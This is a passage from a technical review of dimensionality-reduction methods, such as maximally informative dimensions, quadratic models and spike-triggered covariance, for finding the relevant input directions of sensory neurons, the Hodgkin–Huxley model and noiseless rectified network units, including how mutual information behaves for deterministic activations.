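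A joint search avoids these biases because it scores all the directions together. Rowekamp and Sharpee still added directions one by one, but readjusted the earlier ones every 100th step. They compared joint and sequential search on a simulated cell with two relevant directions, each a short film of three 16 by 16 pixel frames. They measured overlap as the geometric mean of the cosines of the angles between the true and estimated subspaces. With about 50,000 frames of noise, the two strategies performed about equally well, with overlaps of 0.83 for sequential search and 0.80 for joint search. With the same number of natural frames, sequential search reached 0.60 and joint search 0.875. The jointly fitted directions explained 90% of the information in new responses, compared with 63% for the sequential ones.

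Projection pursuit regression, another sequential method, models the response as a sum of functions of one projection each, f1(s1) + f2(s2) + ..., and fits each new function to what the earlier ones did not predict. Rowekamp and Sharpee tested it on a cell with three relevant directions, in which activity along one direction divides the response to the other two, so no such sum describes the cell exactly. Projection pursuit reached an overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for joint MID. Sequential MID did not improve with more spikes from this cell, so its error came from its sequential strategy rather than too little data.

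Joint search also beat both sequential methods on recordings from 47 V1 cells responding to natural scenes. For one simple cell, which fired 11,463 spikes over 49,152 frames, the first direction explained 30% of the information, two explained 55%, and three explained 73%. The third direction added 18 percentage points, so this cell may well have more than three relevant directions, though errors in the estimated directions could also account for part of the missing 27%.

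### Quadratic functions of the input

Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues (2011), in *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models*, replaced the histogram with a formula whose size does not depend on the number of relevant directions:

P(spike | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − h·x − xᵀJx)).

The number a sets the overall firing rate, and h is a vector with one weight per input value. The term xᵀJx is a weighted sum of the products of every pair of input values, with the weights given by the entries of the matrix J. For a complex cell that responds to s1² + s2², J is v1v1ᵀ + v2v2ᵀ, and its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the relevant plane. The vector h can contribute one more direction. Noise makes every estimated eigenvalue differ from zero, so Fitzgerald and colleagues kept only those that stood out from the eigenvalues of 500 random matrices.

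This minimum-information model is the most random of all the models that reproduce a cell's firing rate, spike-triggered average and spike-triggered covariance (STC), so the spikes carry the least information under it. It extends STC to photographs because the fit matches the model's averages to the cell's on the photographs shown, without using a formula that holds only for Gaussian inputs. The likelihood also has no lower peaks where a search for the best fit could get stuck.

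The maximum-information model keeps the quadratic expression but uses the data to estimate the curve that turns it into a firing rate. The expression gives one number per input, so MID needs only a one-dimensional histogram. MID searches an expanded space that includes both the pixels and the products of pixel pairs.

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated V1 cells shown natural images. One cell had two relevant directions, and the other had six, two that excited it and four that suppressed it. The table gives the overlaps with the true subspaces.

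| Method | Two directions | Six directions |
|---|---|---|
| STC, with the best regularization | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Minimum-information model | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Maximum-information model | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Standard MID | 0.98 | not attempted |

Standard MID is the best choice when it is feasible. The maximum-information model is the more flexible of the two quadratic models, so in principle it should do at least as well as the other. Fitzgerald and colleagues think its search may have become stuck at local maxima.

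They also analysed recordings from macaque cells outside the cortex. Nine were retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, and nine were in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. The animals saw a spot of light that flickered with the irregular statistics of natural light, and each input was the 50 most recent brightness values. The minimum-information model found between two and five relevant directions in every cell. In one retinal cell, the leading two had an overlap of 0.93 with the two directions from standard MID, which captured 92% of the information. The two methods agreed well, but this problem is much easier than modelling a cortical cell's responses to images, because a model with 50 inputs has 1,326 numbers to fit, while one with 900 has more than 400,000.

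#### One feature with many directions

A quadratic function can also be a more natural description of a cell than a list of directions. Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, give the example of an auditory neuron that responds to the power in a frequency band, whatever the exact timing of the sound wave. If the neuron averages this power over a long enough period, its relevant subspace contains many time-shifted copies of the same filter. Yet the response depends on a single number, which they call a stimulus energy:

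e = xᵀQx.

Similarly, a unit that adds up its squared projections onto a bar in 30 different positions has 30 relevant directions but only one energy. Finding the matrix Q takes almost the same search as finding one direction. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient is

∇I(Q) = ∫ de P(e) [⟨xxᵀ | e, spike⟩ − ⟨xxᵀ | e⟩] · (d/de) f(e).

Each slice now contains the inputs with the same energy, and the search compares their average pairwise products instead of the average inputs themselves.

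Rajan and Bialek tested the method on a simulated auditory neuron that fired about 50,000 spikes during 42 minutes of zebra finch song. Its 300-by-300 matrix had 45,150 independent entries, only slightly fewer than the number of spikes. The remaining error was less than 5% of the typical difference between two unrelated random matrices. But the true matrix had a fairly simple structure, and in separate tests with random matrices, accuracy depended on the number of spikes per independent entry.

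When data are scarce, an experimenter can restrict the matrix Q. Rajan and Bialek built it from a few vectors, Q = v1v1ᵀ + ... + vpvpᵀ. For a complex cell with 900-pixel inputs and p = 2, this reduces the number of parameters from 405,450 to 1,800. The search found the right plane from 20,000 image patches, about a tenth of which triggered spikes. Allowing up to five vectors did no harm, since the extra ones stayed within the true plane and the information did not rise. Kaardal, Theunissen and Sharpee (2017), in *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations*, also argue for restricted models, because expanding the input space without adding data makes the estimates less accurate.

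A single energy takes the same value for a photograph and its negative, so it cannot describe a cell that responds to a bright bar but not to a dark one. The models of Fitzgerald and colleagues avoid this problem by including the linear term h·x, but they still assume that the cell's response depends on the stimulus only through one quadratic expression.

The assumption seems reasonable for early sensory cells. *Minimal Models of Multidimensional Computations* reports that second-order models were sufficient for neurons early in the visual pathway, while the spike-triggered average alone was not. *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex* describes how Kozlov and Gentner also used the minimum-information model on neurons in the auditory forebrain of songbirds and found that these neurons combined multiple excitatory and inhibitory features.

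### Adding up functions of one or two projections

Williamson and colleagues kept the linear projections and simplified the nonlinearity instead. They wrote the firing rate as

rate = g(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + ...),

where each φ is a fixed, smooth bump, each α is a weight fitted to the data, and g keeps the rate positive. In the simplest version, each bump depends on only one projection. The model then adds up a separate curve for each direction and passes the total through g. If g is an exponential, the curves multiply instead of adding, so the model is more flexible than projection pursuit. A richer version uses bumps that depend on two projections at once.

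This greatly reduces the number of values needed to describe the nonlinearity. The table gives the counts for eight directions, with three bumps per axis in the smooth models.

| Nonlinearity | What it assumes | Values to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram, 10 bins per axis | the rate is constant within each bin | 100,000,000 |
| Bumps on all eight projections | the rate varies smoothly | 6,561 |
| Bumps on pairs of projections | projections interact in pairs, apart from the effect of g | 252 |
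| Bumps on single projections | projections interact only through g | 24 |

The search can choose the axes, which makes the additive assumption less restrictive. For example, the response of a cell to the product s1·s2 is not additive along s1 and s2, but it can be described along the rotated axes u = (s1 + s2)/√2 and w = (s1 − s2)/√2, since the product equals (u² − w²)/2. The individual directions in this model therefore depend on the assumed form of the nonlinearity as well as on the cell, unlike in standard MID.

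#### Eight directions in macaque V1

Williamson and colleagues tested this approach on published recordings of 59 simple and complex cells from macaque V1. The animals had watched 8 to 32 parallel bars that flickered randomly between black and white, 100 times a second. Each input covered the ten most recent frames, so the input spaces had between 80 and 320 dimensions. They compared the models on the 16 cells with at least eight informative directions, fitting each model to 80% of the data and measuring the single-spike information on the remaining 20%.

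The comparison covered three models. The first, iSTAC, computes its directions from the spike-triggered average and covariance and assumes that the firing rate is the exponential of a quadratic function. The second, an additive model, used three bumps per direction. The third used a full grid of bumps on all the projections to represent standard MID. The additive model captured more held-out information than iSTAC at every number of directions up to eight. The full grid did slightly better than the additive model with up to four directions, so the additive assumption reduced accuracy slightly, but fitting the full grid with more than four directions required too much computation. Fitting eight directions with the additive model to 30 minutes of data took about four hours on a desktop computer.

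The choice of model also changed which directions ranked highest. In one complex cell, iSTAC ranked two suppressive directions third and fourth, whereas the additive model's four most informative directions were all excitatory. The same tendency appeared across the population, so a researcher who describes a cell by its top few directions may be describing a property of the fitted nonlinearity.

This test shows that fitting eight directions jointly to real cortical data is practical. It is weaker evidence about natural images, because the bars flickered independently of one another and the stimulus therefore lacked the correlations that cause problems for other methods.

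### Directions taken from a deep-network model

A more recent approach fits a deep network to the neuron, then looks for the relevant subspace. In *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) recorded from the auditory cortex of four ferrets while playing thousands of short natural sounds. They trained a four-layer network to predict the responses at each recording site. All the neurons at a site shared the first three layers, so data from one neuron helped fit the others.

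Wingert and colleagues then computed the gradient of a neuron's predicted response with respect to the sound at each moment. These gradients stay within the relevant subspace, so they could look for its main axes by using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the gradients vary most. For most neurons, between 2 and 11 directions, with a mean of 7, accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

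A large share of gradient variance does not guarantee that the directions predict the neuron well. In a separate test, a new two-layer network that received only the projections onto those directions predicted held-out responses almost as accurately as the original network. A second-order polynomial of the same projections did better than a linear model but worse than the network. Quadratic models would therefore miss part of how these cortical neurons respond, even with the right directions.

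The result depends on how well the fitted network, called a digital twin, models the neuron. For visual neurons, this varies widely. *Letting the neural code speak* kept only twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. That left 84% of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52% of those in V4, a later visual area. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) adds that prediction accuracy does not fully characterize what a twin represents internally.

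Recent studies of visual neurons have tended to address a different question. *Letting the neural code speak* describes each neuron's preferences in words. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* examines the features that drive a neuron most strongly and the changes to an image that leave its response high. Such changes can trace a curved path through input space.

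For a deep unit in an artificial network, the supply of data is no longer the main limit. Suppose the unit takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and depends on 30 directions. Together, these directions have about 4.5 million weights. If the rule of thumb from three directions still held, a rough estimate would take at least 4.5 million inputs that drive the unit above threshold, a large but feasible number for a search. An unrestricted quadratic model would be harder to fit, because its matrix has about 11 billion entries. A histogram with ten bins for each of the 30 projections would have 10^30 bins in total, too many to fill with any feasible number of queries.

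The two-step approach of Wingert and colleagues fits this case better. The unit's own gradients are available, so we don't need to train a twin, and a flexible regression on the projections can replace the histogram. But a regression network with 30 inputs may be nearly as hard to interpret as the unit itself. Plots of the response against one or two projections at a time are easier to read, although they average over the other 28 or 29.

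## The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, a deterministic system with known equations

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a standard simulation of how a neuron fires. Like a network unit, and unlike a cortical cell, it has no noise, and researchers know its equations exactly. The study of this model by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues is therefore the closest early precedent for analysing a trained network. They could also simulate as many spikes as they wanted.

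Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952. Its main equation is

C dV/dt = I(t) − g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) − g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) − g_l (V − V_l).

V is the voltage across a patch of cell membrane, I(t) is the current the experimenter injects, and C is the membrane's capacitance. The last three terms are currents through potassium channels, sodium channels and everything else. The factors n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of potassium and sodium channels that are open, and n, m and h each follow their own equation, which depends on V. During a spike, the sodium channels open quickly and drive the voltage up, then the slower potassium channels open and bring it down. For about 15 milliseconds afterwards, a second spike is hard to trigger.

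The model has four variables, but we cannot infer from this how many input directions matter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of a network with very many variables that switches between two stable states, where a single linear filter of the input might predict every switch. Conversely, a model with only a few equations could follow a very complicated rule for turning inputs into spikes.

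The equations do supply some candidate directions. Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall note in *Single neuron computation* that a neuron close to its resting state behaves almost linearly, so each of its variables is approximately a filtered version of the past current. The filters are decaying exponentials or damped oscillations, and one can calculate them from the equations without simulating spikes. But the firing threshold determines which filters matter, and it depends on the hidden variables as well as the voltage. In simulations with two variables, a straight threshold gave two relevant directions and a bent or curved one gave three.

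### Separating one spike from the last

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues injected a Gaussian noise current whose values stayed correlated for only about 0.2 milliseconds. Each input was 200 samples of current history, so the input space had 200 dimensions. Because the input was Gaussian, they could look for directions with spike-triggered covariance (STC) instead of a MID search. They used single-spike information only to judge the directions they found.

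They analysed only isolated spikes, meaning those that followed at least 60 milliseconds of silence. The reason is clearest in a simpler model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose correct answer is known in advance. Its voltage is a sum of past currents with exponentially fading weights, and it resets to zero after each spike. The reset erases the effect of earlier currents, so the filter extends back only to the last spike. Gaps of different lengths therefore give filters of different lengths, which together span the whole input space. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall applied STC to all the spikes and found that the number of significant directions grew with the amount of data, and that none was the exponential filter. When they used only spikes that followed 75 milliseconds of silence, they recovered the exponential filter almost exactly, along with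 a second direction that reflects the voltage crossing the threshold from below.

A unit in a feedforward network does not need this precaution, because its previous activations do not affect its next one. For the simulated neuron, any current that would have caused a spike during the silence is missing from the sample, so the remaining inputs are not quite Gaussian and the STC theorem is only a guide. The Hodgkin–Huxley analysis, with 80,000 isolated spikes, produced a long series of significant eigenvalues with no obvious cut-off, and most of them came from the silence. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues separated the directions related to the silence from those related to the spike by measuring how much of each direction's weight fell between 60 and 40 milliseconds before the spike, when the current should no longer affect it. This share shrank steadily in the first and fourth directions as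 they added spikes to the sample, so those two were related to the spike itself. Two weaker spike-related directions emerged from much larger samples.

### How many bits a noiseless spike carries

Single-spike information is the average of (r/r̄) log2(r/r̄) over time, where r is the firing rate at each moment and r̄ is the mean rate. In a noisy cell such as the fly's H1, r is a smooth curve, and the average settles at a finite value as the time bins shrink. A deterministic neuron fires at exact moments. If time is divided into bins of width Δt, narrow enough to hold at most one spike, then r is 1/Δt in the bins with a spike and zero in all the others. The bins with a spike make up a fraction r̄Δt of the total, so

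I_spike = r̄Δt × (1/(r̄Δt)) × log2(1/(r̄Δt)) = −log2(r̄Δt).

Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second on average. With bins of 1 millisecond, r̄Δt is 0.01, and a spike carries −log2 0.01, or 6.6 bits. Anyone who knows the input can therefore pick out the right bin from about 100. A spike carries 5.1 bits with 3-millisecond bins and 16.6 bits with 1-microsecond bins. Each halving of Δt adds exactly one bit, so the information per spike grows without limit as the bins shrink, even though the neuron stays the same.

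For isolated spikes, the calculation has to leave out moments when such a spike was impossible because the last one was too recent. If P_silence is the fraction of time that follows a long enough silence, the information becomes

I_iso = −log2(r_iso Δt / P_silence),

where r_iso is the mean rate of isolated spikes. The ratio in brackets is the probability of a spike in a bin where one could have occurred.

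In a living cell, noise limits the useful time resolution. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite simulations with realistic channel noise in which spike times were reproducible to within 1 or 2 milliseconds. *Thinking about the brain* makes a similar point about spike trains, that finer timing always increases the capacity of the code, but only experiments can show whether the brain is precise enough to use it. A network unit has no such limit, and its activation threshold plays the role of Δt. A unit that exceeds its threshold on 5% of inputs carries 4.3 bits per event, and raising the threshold so that only 1% of inputs exceed it increases this to 6.6 bits. Without a threshold, the mutual information between the input and a continuous, noiseless activation is generally infinite.

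### Two flat directions

The first of the two spike-related directions closely resembled the spike-triggered average (STA), and the second was close to the time derivative of the first. Both respond mainly to changes in the current rather than to its total. No combination of them simply adds up the current, so the neuron is not the integrator that textbook simplifications often assume.

A filter followed by a threshold would also produce a direction and its derivative, so this pair alone does not distinguish the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron from a simple threshold. With a simple threshold, spikes would occur only while the filtered current was rising, and the projections onto the derivative would all be positive and less spread out than usual. In the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, they were positive and negative almost equally often, and more spread out than usual. The inputs that triggered spikes formed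 a curved band on the plane of the two directions.

The band also had fuzzy edges. A deterministic neuron should have a sharp boundary between inputs that cause a spike and inputs that do not, so the fuzziness had to come either from the finite time bins or from something missing in the description. Comparing the captured information with the total shows how much is missing:

| Description | Most bits captured | Largest share of the total |
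|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the STA | about 3.2 | lower than for two directions |
| Two flat directions from STC | about 4.1 | 75%, at 3 ms |
| Two curved dimensions | 4.8 | about 90%, near 1 ms |

The second flat direction adds 0.9 bits, which narrows down the time of the spike by a factor of almost two. But the information captured by both flat descriptions levels off as the bins shrink, because they locate a spike only to within a few milliseconds, while the total keeps rising. For example, when the total is 8.2 bits, two flat directions capture half of it, and halving Δt again reduces their share to 45%.

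Such a percentage is therefore meaningful only together with the resolution, and it also depends on the input distribution. *What can a single neuron compute?*, an earlier version of the study by Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek, used noise with a longer correlation time and found that two directions captured nearly 70% at best, at 5.5 milliseconds, and levelled off at about 5 bits. STC also does not choose directions to maximize information, so a MID search might have found a flat pair that captured somewhat more than 75%.

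### Letting the second direction turn

The obvious remedy is to add more flat directions. The next two looked like higher-order derivatives of the first, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubted that one or two more terms of such a series would make a qualitative difference. They let the description curve instead, in four steps:

1. Project the current history before each of the 80,000 spikes onto the STA.
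2. Sort the spikes by this projection into eight slices of 10,000.
3. Average the histories in each slice separately.
4. Remove the part of each average that lies along the STA. What remains is the second direction for that slice.

Each input still has only two coordinates, its projection onto the STA and its projection onto the second direction of the slice it falls in. But the second direction changes from slice to slice, so the description approximates a curved surface with flat strips. If the relevant subspace were a plane and the input were Gaussian white noise, the second direction would be the same in every slice, apart from its sign and sampling error. In the simulation, the eight second directions spanned at least four independent dimensions besides the STA.

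On its own, that result would also fit a neuron with five relevant directions that combine in some complicated way. The evidence for a curved surface is that two curved coordinates captured about 90% of the information at a resolution near 1 millisecond. The same upper bound applies to curved coordinates as to flat directions. Comparing 75% with 90% slightly understates the difference, because the 90% comes from a finer resolution, where the total information is larger. However, the curved description is more flexible. It uses nine lists of 200 weights where the flat one uses two, although all nine come from simple averages and none was adjusted to raise the score.

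#### Why flat directions are a poor substitute

Part of the explanation lies in timing. Suppose the same waveform f(t) precedes every spike, but arrives slightly earlier or later each time. A waveform shifted by a small time δ is

f(t + δ) = f(t) + δ f′(t) + ½δ² f″(t) + ...

Only one number, δ, varies, but each term on the right adds another flat direction. The amount of f″ is always half the square of the amount of f′, so the waveforms lie on a curve, and a flat description has to include the empty space around it. A histogram over five directions with ten bins each has 100,000 bins, more than the number of spikes in the analysis, while a histogram over two curved coordinates needs only 100. Similarly, STC could not resolve more than two spike-related directions from 80,000 spikes, although the slicing method worked with the same number.

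Hong and colleagues found such shifts in simpler, two-variable relatives of the Hodgkin–Huxley model. A spike becomes inevitable when the neuron's state crosses a curved threshold, but an experimenter records it only when the voltage passes a fixed level. The delay between the two depends on a hidden variable, so it looks like noise even though the equations determine it completely. Aligning the inputs to the curved threshold sharpened the STA of one model considerably. For the full Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, where the threshold is much harder to locate, they showed only that the main directions span the same space as the STA and its time derivatives. This result is consistent with timing shifts but does not establish that they cause all of the curvature.

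A curved threshold can also make a fixed neuron appear to adapt, because stronger noise drives the neuron to parts of the threshold that weaker noise rarely reaches. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, this changed both the STA and the leading STC directions. Even with a straight threshold, the STA mixes the filter with its derivative, and the derivative's share grows as the noise gets stronger. A network unit with frozen weights can appear to adapt in the same way.

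### How much curvature to allow

If the description is allowed to curve enough, any deterministic system can be described with one dimension, because its own output can serve as the coordinate. That coordinate captures all the information but doesn't explain how the system produces its output. The 90% figure is informative because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allowed only eight flat strips. They avoided more general methods for finding curved surfaces because those methods leave the relevant features implicit.

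Mathematicians face the same trade-off when they approximate functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. *Nonlinear Level Set Learning for Function Approximation on Sparse Data* (2021) reports that a function's gradients often spread over many directions, which makes a linear reduction ineffective. The method in *Active Manifolds* (2019) instead follows the gradient through input space and records the function's value along the resulting curve. This gives the value at any input connected to the curve by a path of constant output. For the function s1² + s2², the curve is a straight line outwards from the centre, and each circle around the centre meets it once. *Learning nonlinear level sets for dimensionality reduction in function approximation* (2019) uses function values and gradients to train an invertible change of coordinates, so that the output depends on only a few of the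 new coordinates. Both methods suit a network unit, whose gradients are available, but someone still has to interpret the new coordinates.

Sometimes the meaning is simple, as with the bar that could appear anywhere in a patch. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes "texture cells" that respond strongly to many crops of one texture, so the crop's horizontal and vertical positions can serve as the two coordinates.

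It is easier to check whether a flat description is adequate for a thresholded network unit than for a recorded cell. The total information is −log2 P(spike), so it can be calculated by counting how often the unit exceeds its threshold, without repeating stimuli. If a unit exceeds its threshold on 1% of inputs and its two best flat directions capture 4 of the 6.6 bits, then, apart from sampling error, the description is incomplete. The missing 2.6 bits could come from further flat directions or from curvature. Sorting the inputs into slices, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did, can help distinguish the two.

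## A single rectified unit with no noise in its output

The simplest unit in a modern network computes

a = max(0, w·x + b).

Here w is the list of weights on the input x, and b is a constant called the bias. The unit is rectified because it replaces negative totals with zero. Its one relevant direction is w scaled to length 1. Because we know this direction without searching, the unit is a good test of what a search should maximize when the output has no noise.

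### The noise model hidden in MID

The histogram version of MID implicitly assumes that a neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next according to a Poisson distribution. Williamson and colleagues proved that this version is exactly a maximum-likelihood fit of a linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, meaning that it picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable under that model. In the model, the cell projects the input onto v, a nonlinearity turns the projection into an average spike count, and the actual count follows a Poisson distribution around that average. A Poisson count arises when spikes occur independently of one another, and its variance equals its mean.

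The proof takes only a few lines. Choose a direction v and sort the N inputs into bins by their projection. Bin i contains N_i inputs, which caused n_i of the n spikes. If the model's average count in bin i is λ_i, the log-probability of the data is

L = Σ (n_i ln λ_i − N_i λ_i) − C,

where C depends on the recorded counts but not on v or λ_i. Setting the derivative with respect to λ_i to zero gives λ_i = n_i/N_i, the observed average count in the bin. The terms N_i λ_i then add up to n for every choice of v. MID's two histograms are p_i = N_i/N for all inputs and q_i = n_i/n for inputs that preceded spikes, so λ_i = (n/N)(q_i/p_i). Substituting this into L gives

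L = n Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i) + n ln(n/N) − n − C.

The sum is MID's score I(v), apart from a factor of ln 2 that converts bits to natural units, and no other term contains v. The direction with the highest score therefore also has the highest likelihood. This proof holds for any amount of data and any width of time bin, whereas earlier work had established the result only in a limit.

### Cells that break the Poisson assumption

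A noiseless unit is far from Poisson because its response to a given input has no variance. Williamson and colleagues tested MID on several artificial cells that violate the Poisson assumption in different ways.

Williamson and colleagues' first cell either fires once or stays silent. The inputs lie on the right half of a circle, and the firing probability rises steadily from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The most informative axis is vertical, but the axis found by MID was tilted by 16 degrees. They attribute the tilt to the silences, which MID does not take into account, and report that more data would not remove it.

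If one direction fully determines a cell's firing probability, ignoring silences does not by itself move the peak, so the silences cannot fully explain the tilt. Every point on the half-circle has a different height, so with fine enough bins the vertical axis preserves all the single-spike information, and no other axis can score higher. With wide bins, points near the bottom of the half-circle share a bin because their heights are almost the same, even though their firing probabilities are very different in relative terms. Tilting the axis separates these points, so the size of the tilt must depend on the bin width.

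Leaving out the silences can change which direction MID finds when the search allows too few directions. Another of Williamson and colleagues' cells had two relevant directions, one that excited it and one that suppressed it. When they counted both spikes and silences, one direction carried 13% more information than the other. MID, searching for a single direction, returned the less informative one, an error of 90 degrees.

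They also proved that, for cells that fire rarely, the fraction of the information carried by silences is at least half the fraction of time bins that contain a spike. If 20% of the bins contain a spike, MID misses at least 10% of the information. The loss is much larger for a noiseless on/off unit. If such a unit is on for a fraction p of its inputs, "on" events contribute p log2(1/p) bits per input and "off" events contribute (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)). The "off" share is 50% when p is one half, 25% when p is 5%, and 18% when p is 1%.

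The example closest to a network unit is a deterministic cell that fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes depending on the input's horizontal position. MID ignores inputs that caused no spikes and counts each input that caused two as two independent observations. Williamson and colleagues compared it with an estimator that treats 0, 1 and 2 as three separate symbols, which had an 18% lower average error. It did better because inputs with the same projection onto the correct direction always cause the same number of spikes in this cell. If a narrow slice along a guessed direction contains a mixture of counts, that direction must be wrong, whereas under a Poisson model some mixture can occur by chance.

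MID failed completely on the last cell, which always fired one spike for some inputs and fired either 0 or 2 spikes with equal probability for others. The average count was the same in both cases, so every direction scored about zero. A search that includes all of a noiseless unit's relevant directions cannot miss a dependence in this way, because the unit's average response to an input is its only response to that input.

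### Why the mutual information is infinite

The full mutual information between a continuous input and a noiseless, continuous activation is usually infinite, so maximizing it is not generally a way to avoid the Poisson assumption. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that the information is infinite for networks whose activation functions always have a positive slope, such as the S-shaped tanh, and for "leaky" rectifiers, which let through a small fraction of negative totals. The theorem requires the inputs to have a continuous component and holds for almost every choice of weights.

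It excludes the plain rectifier, because a unit that is off for every input carries no information at all. With Gaussian inputs, however, a single rectified unit with nonzero weights is sometimes on, and its activation then varies continuously. Suppose each input value is an independent standard Gaussian, w has length 1 and b is 0. If we round the activation to bins of width δ, it carries about

1.52 + ½ log2(1/δ) bits.

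The information is 3.2 bits with bins of 0.1 and 4.8 bits with bins of 0.01. Halving the bin width adds half a bit, because the unit is on for half of the inputs, so the information grows without limit as the bins shrink. Spike times in a deterministic neuron have the same problem.

A search can still find w when the total information is infinite. *Max-Sliced Mutual Information* (Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald, 2023) maximizes the mutual information between projections of two variables, much as MID does for inputs and spikes. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the information is −½ log2(1 − ρ²). For a unit without the rectifier, a guessed direction at an angle θ to w gives ρ = cos θ and a score of −log2(sin θ). The score is 0.5 bits at 45 degrees, 2.5 bits at 10 degrees, and infinite at 0, so the correct direction is easy to identify.

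But we can't tell from an infinite score whether a description is complete. Consider the activation max(0, s1) + max(0, s2), where s1 and s2 are projections onto two perpendicular directions. Whenever s1 is positive and s2 is negative, the activation equals s1 exactly. This makes the mutual information between the activation and s1 infinite, so adding the second direction does not raise the score.

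### Binning the activation or adding noise

Researchers usually get a finite number by sorting activations into bins or adding random noise to them. Both methods were central to a dispute about the information bottleneck theory, which treats learning as keeping information about the correct answer while discarding other information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby had divided the range of each tanh activation into 30 equal bins and reported that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and later lose some of it.

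Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the loss in tanh networks but did not find it in rectified ones. They explained the difference with a single unit that receives a Gaussian input. As the weight w of a tanh unit grows, the binned information first rises and then falls towards 1 bit, because nearly all activations end up close to −1 or 1. For a rectified unit, the binned information grows without bound. Doubling w has the same effect as halving the width of the bins, although the unit still responds to the same direction. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the tanh units' inputs, the loss disappeared from most layers.

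The network in this dispute had only 4,096 possible inputs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information in such a tanh network is 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, for almost any weights. The reported changes therefore came from the estimation method. They concluded that the binned estimate measures how tightly the activations cluster.

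They made the information finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use. A network trained on handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, about 51 with a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 with a level of 0.5. When the noise is small, the mutual information is a real property of a network that works as well as the original. If the noise exists only in the analysis, its level is arbitrary. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, dividing one layer's weights in a linear network by c and multiplying the next layer's by c changes the calculated information but not the network's output.

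Later studies mostly accept this criticism. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls estimating the information in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile", and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) accepts only a geometric interpretation of such estimates. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), confirmed that different ways of binning lead to opposite conclusions. They turned to low-precision networks, whose activations take so few values that the exact information is finite and meaningful. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, include weak noise in their model of the network, which lets them use information theory.

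Binning matters to a search for directions if it changes the relevant subspace. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017) studied this problem in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* for computer simulations, which are also deterministic functions of many inputs. They use a statistical result that applying any function to the response can remove relevant directions but never add any. A strictly increasing function keeps them all, but binning is not strictly increasing, so it can lose directions.

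The threshold for counting the unit as "on" can also change which direction looks most important. Suppose an activation is the sum of two parts, one that equals 1 whenever s1 is positive and another that equals 6 whenever s2 is in its top 1%. With a threshold of 0.5, almost all "on" events come from a positive s1, but with a threshold of 2, they depend only on s2.

If noise is added to the output of a unit with one relevant direction, the information still peaks at that direction, but the percentage that a wrong direction captures depends on the noise level. For the Gaussian unit without a rectifier, a direction 45 degrees from w captures 42% of the information if the noise is as large as the signal, 15% if it is a tenth as large, and 8% if it is a hundredth as large.

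### Treating the activation as a firing rate

A better solution uses the activation in place of a firing rate. The single-spike information of a neuron is the average of (r/r̄) log2(r/r̄), where r is its firing rate and r̄ the mean rate. Physiologists use this formula routinely, for example in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*. Replacing the rate with a non-negative activation gives

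J = E[(a/ā) log2(a/ā)],

where E is the average over the input distribution and ā is the mean activation. Inputs with zero activation contribute zero. For a guessed direction v, let a_v(s) be the average activation of all inputs whose projection is s. The score to maximize is

J(v) = E[(a_v/ā) log2(a_v/ā)].

The program for MID hardly changes. Each input adds its activation to a histogram bin instead of its spike count. The proof of the Poisson equivalence still works when n_i is a sum of activations rather than a number of spikes. One can therefore also fit a smooth nonlinearity by maximizing the Poisson formula with activations in place of counts.

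J does not change when all activations double. We can compute it without binning the activation, although estimating J(v) still requires bins or a smooth curve for the projection. J is finite for a rectified unit with Gaussian inputs because the activation grows only in proportion to the input and large inputs are extremely rare.

J is the information, in bits, per spike of an imaginary Poisson neuron whose firing rate is proportional to the activation. It doesn't measure how much the unit transmits to the next layer, and for a network unit it is best understood as a way to compare directions. Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with fluorescence imaging, which records a continuous brightness instead of spikes. Climer and Dombeck (2021), in *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging*, warn that the usual information measures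 were not designed for signals of variable amplitude. They tested these measures on simulated recordings in which the information was known.

#### When the score reaches its maximum

Suppose we draw inputs with probability proportional to their activation. This produces a new distribution,

Q(x) = P(x) a(x)/ā,

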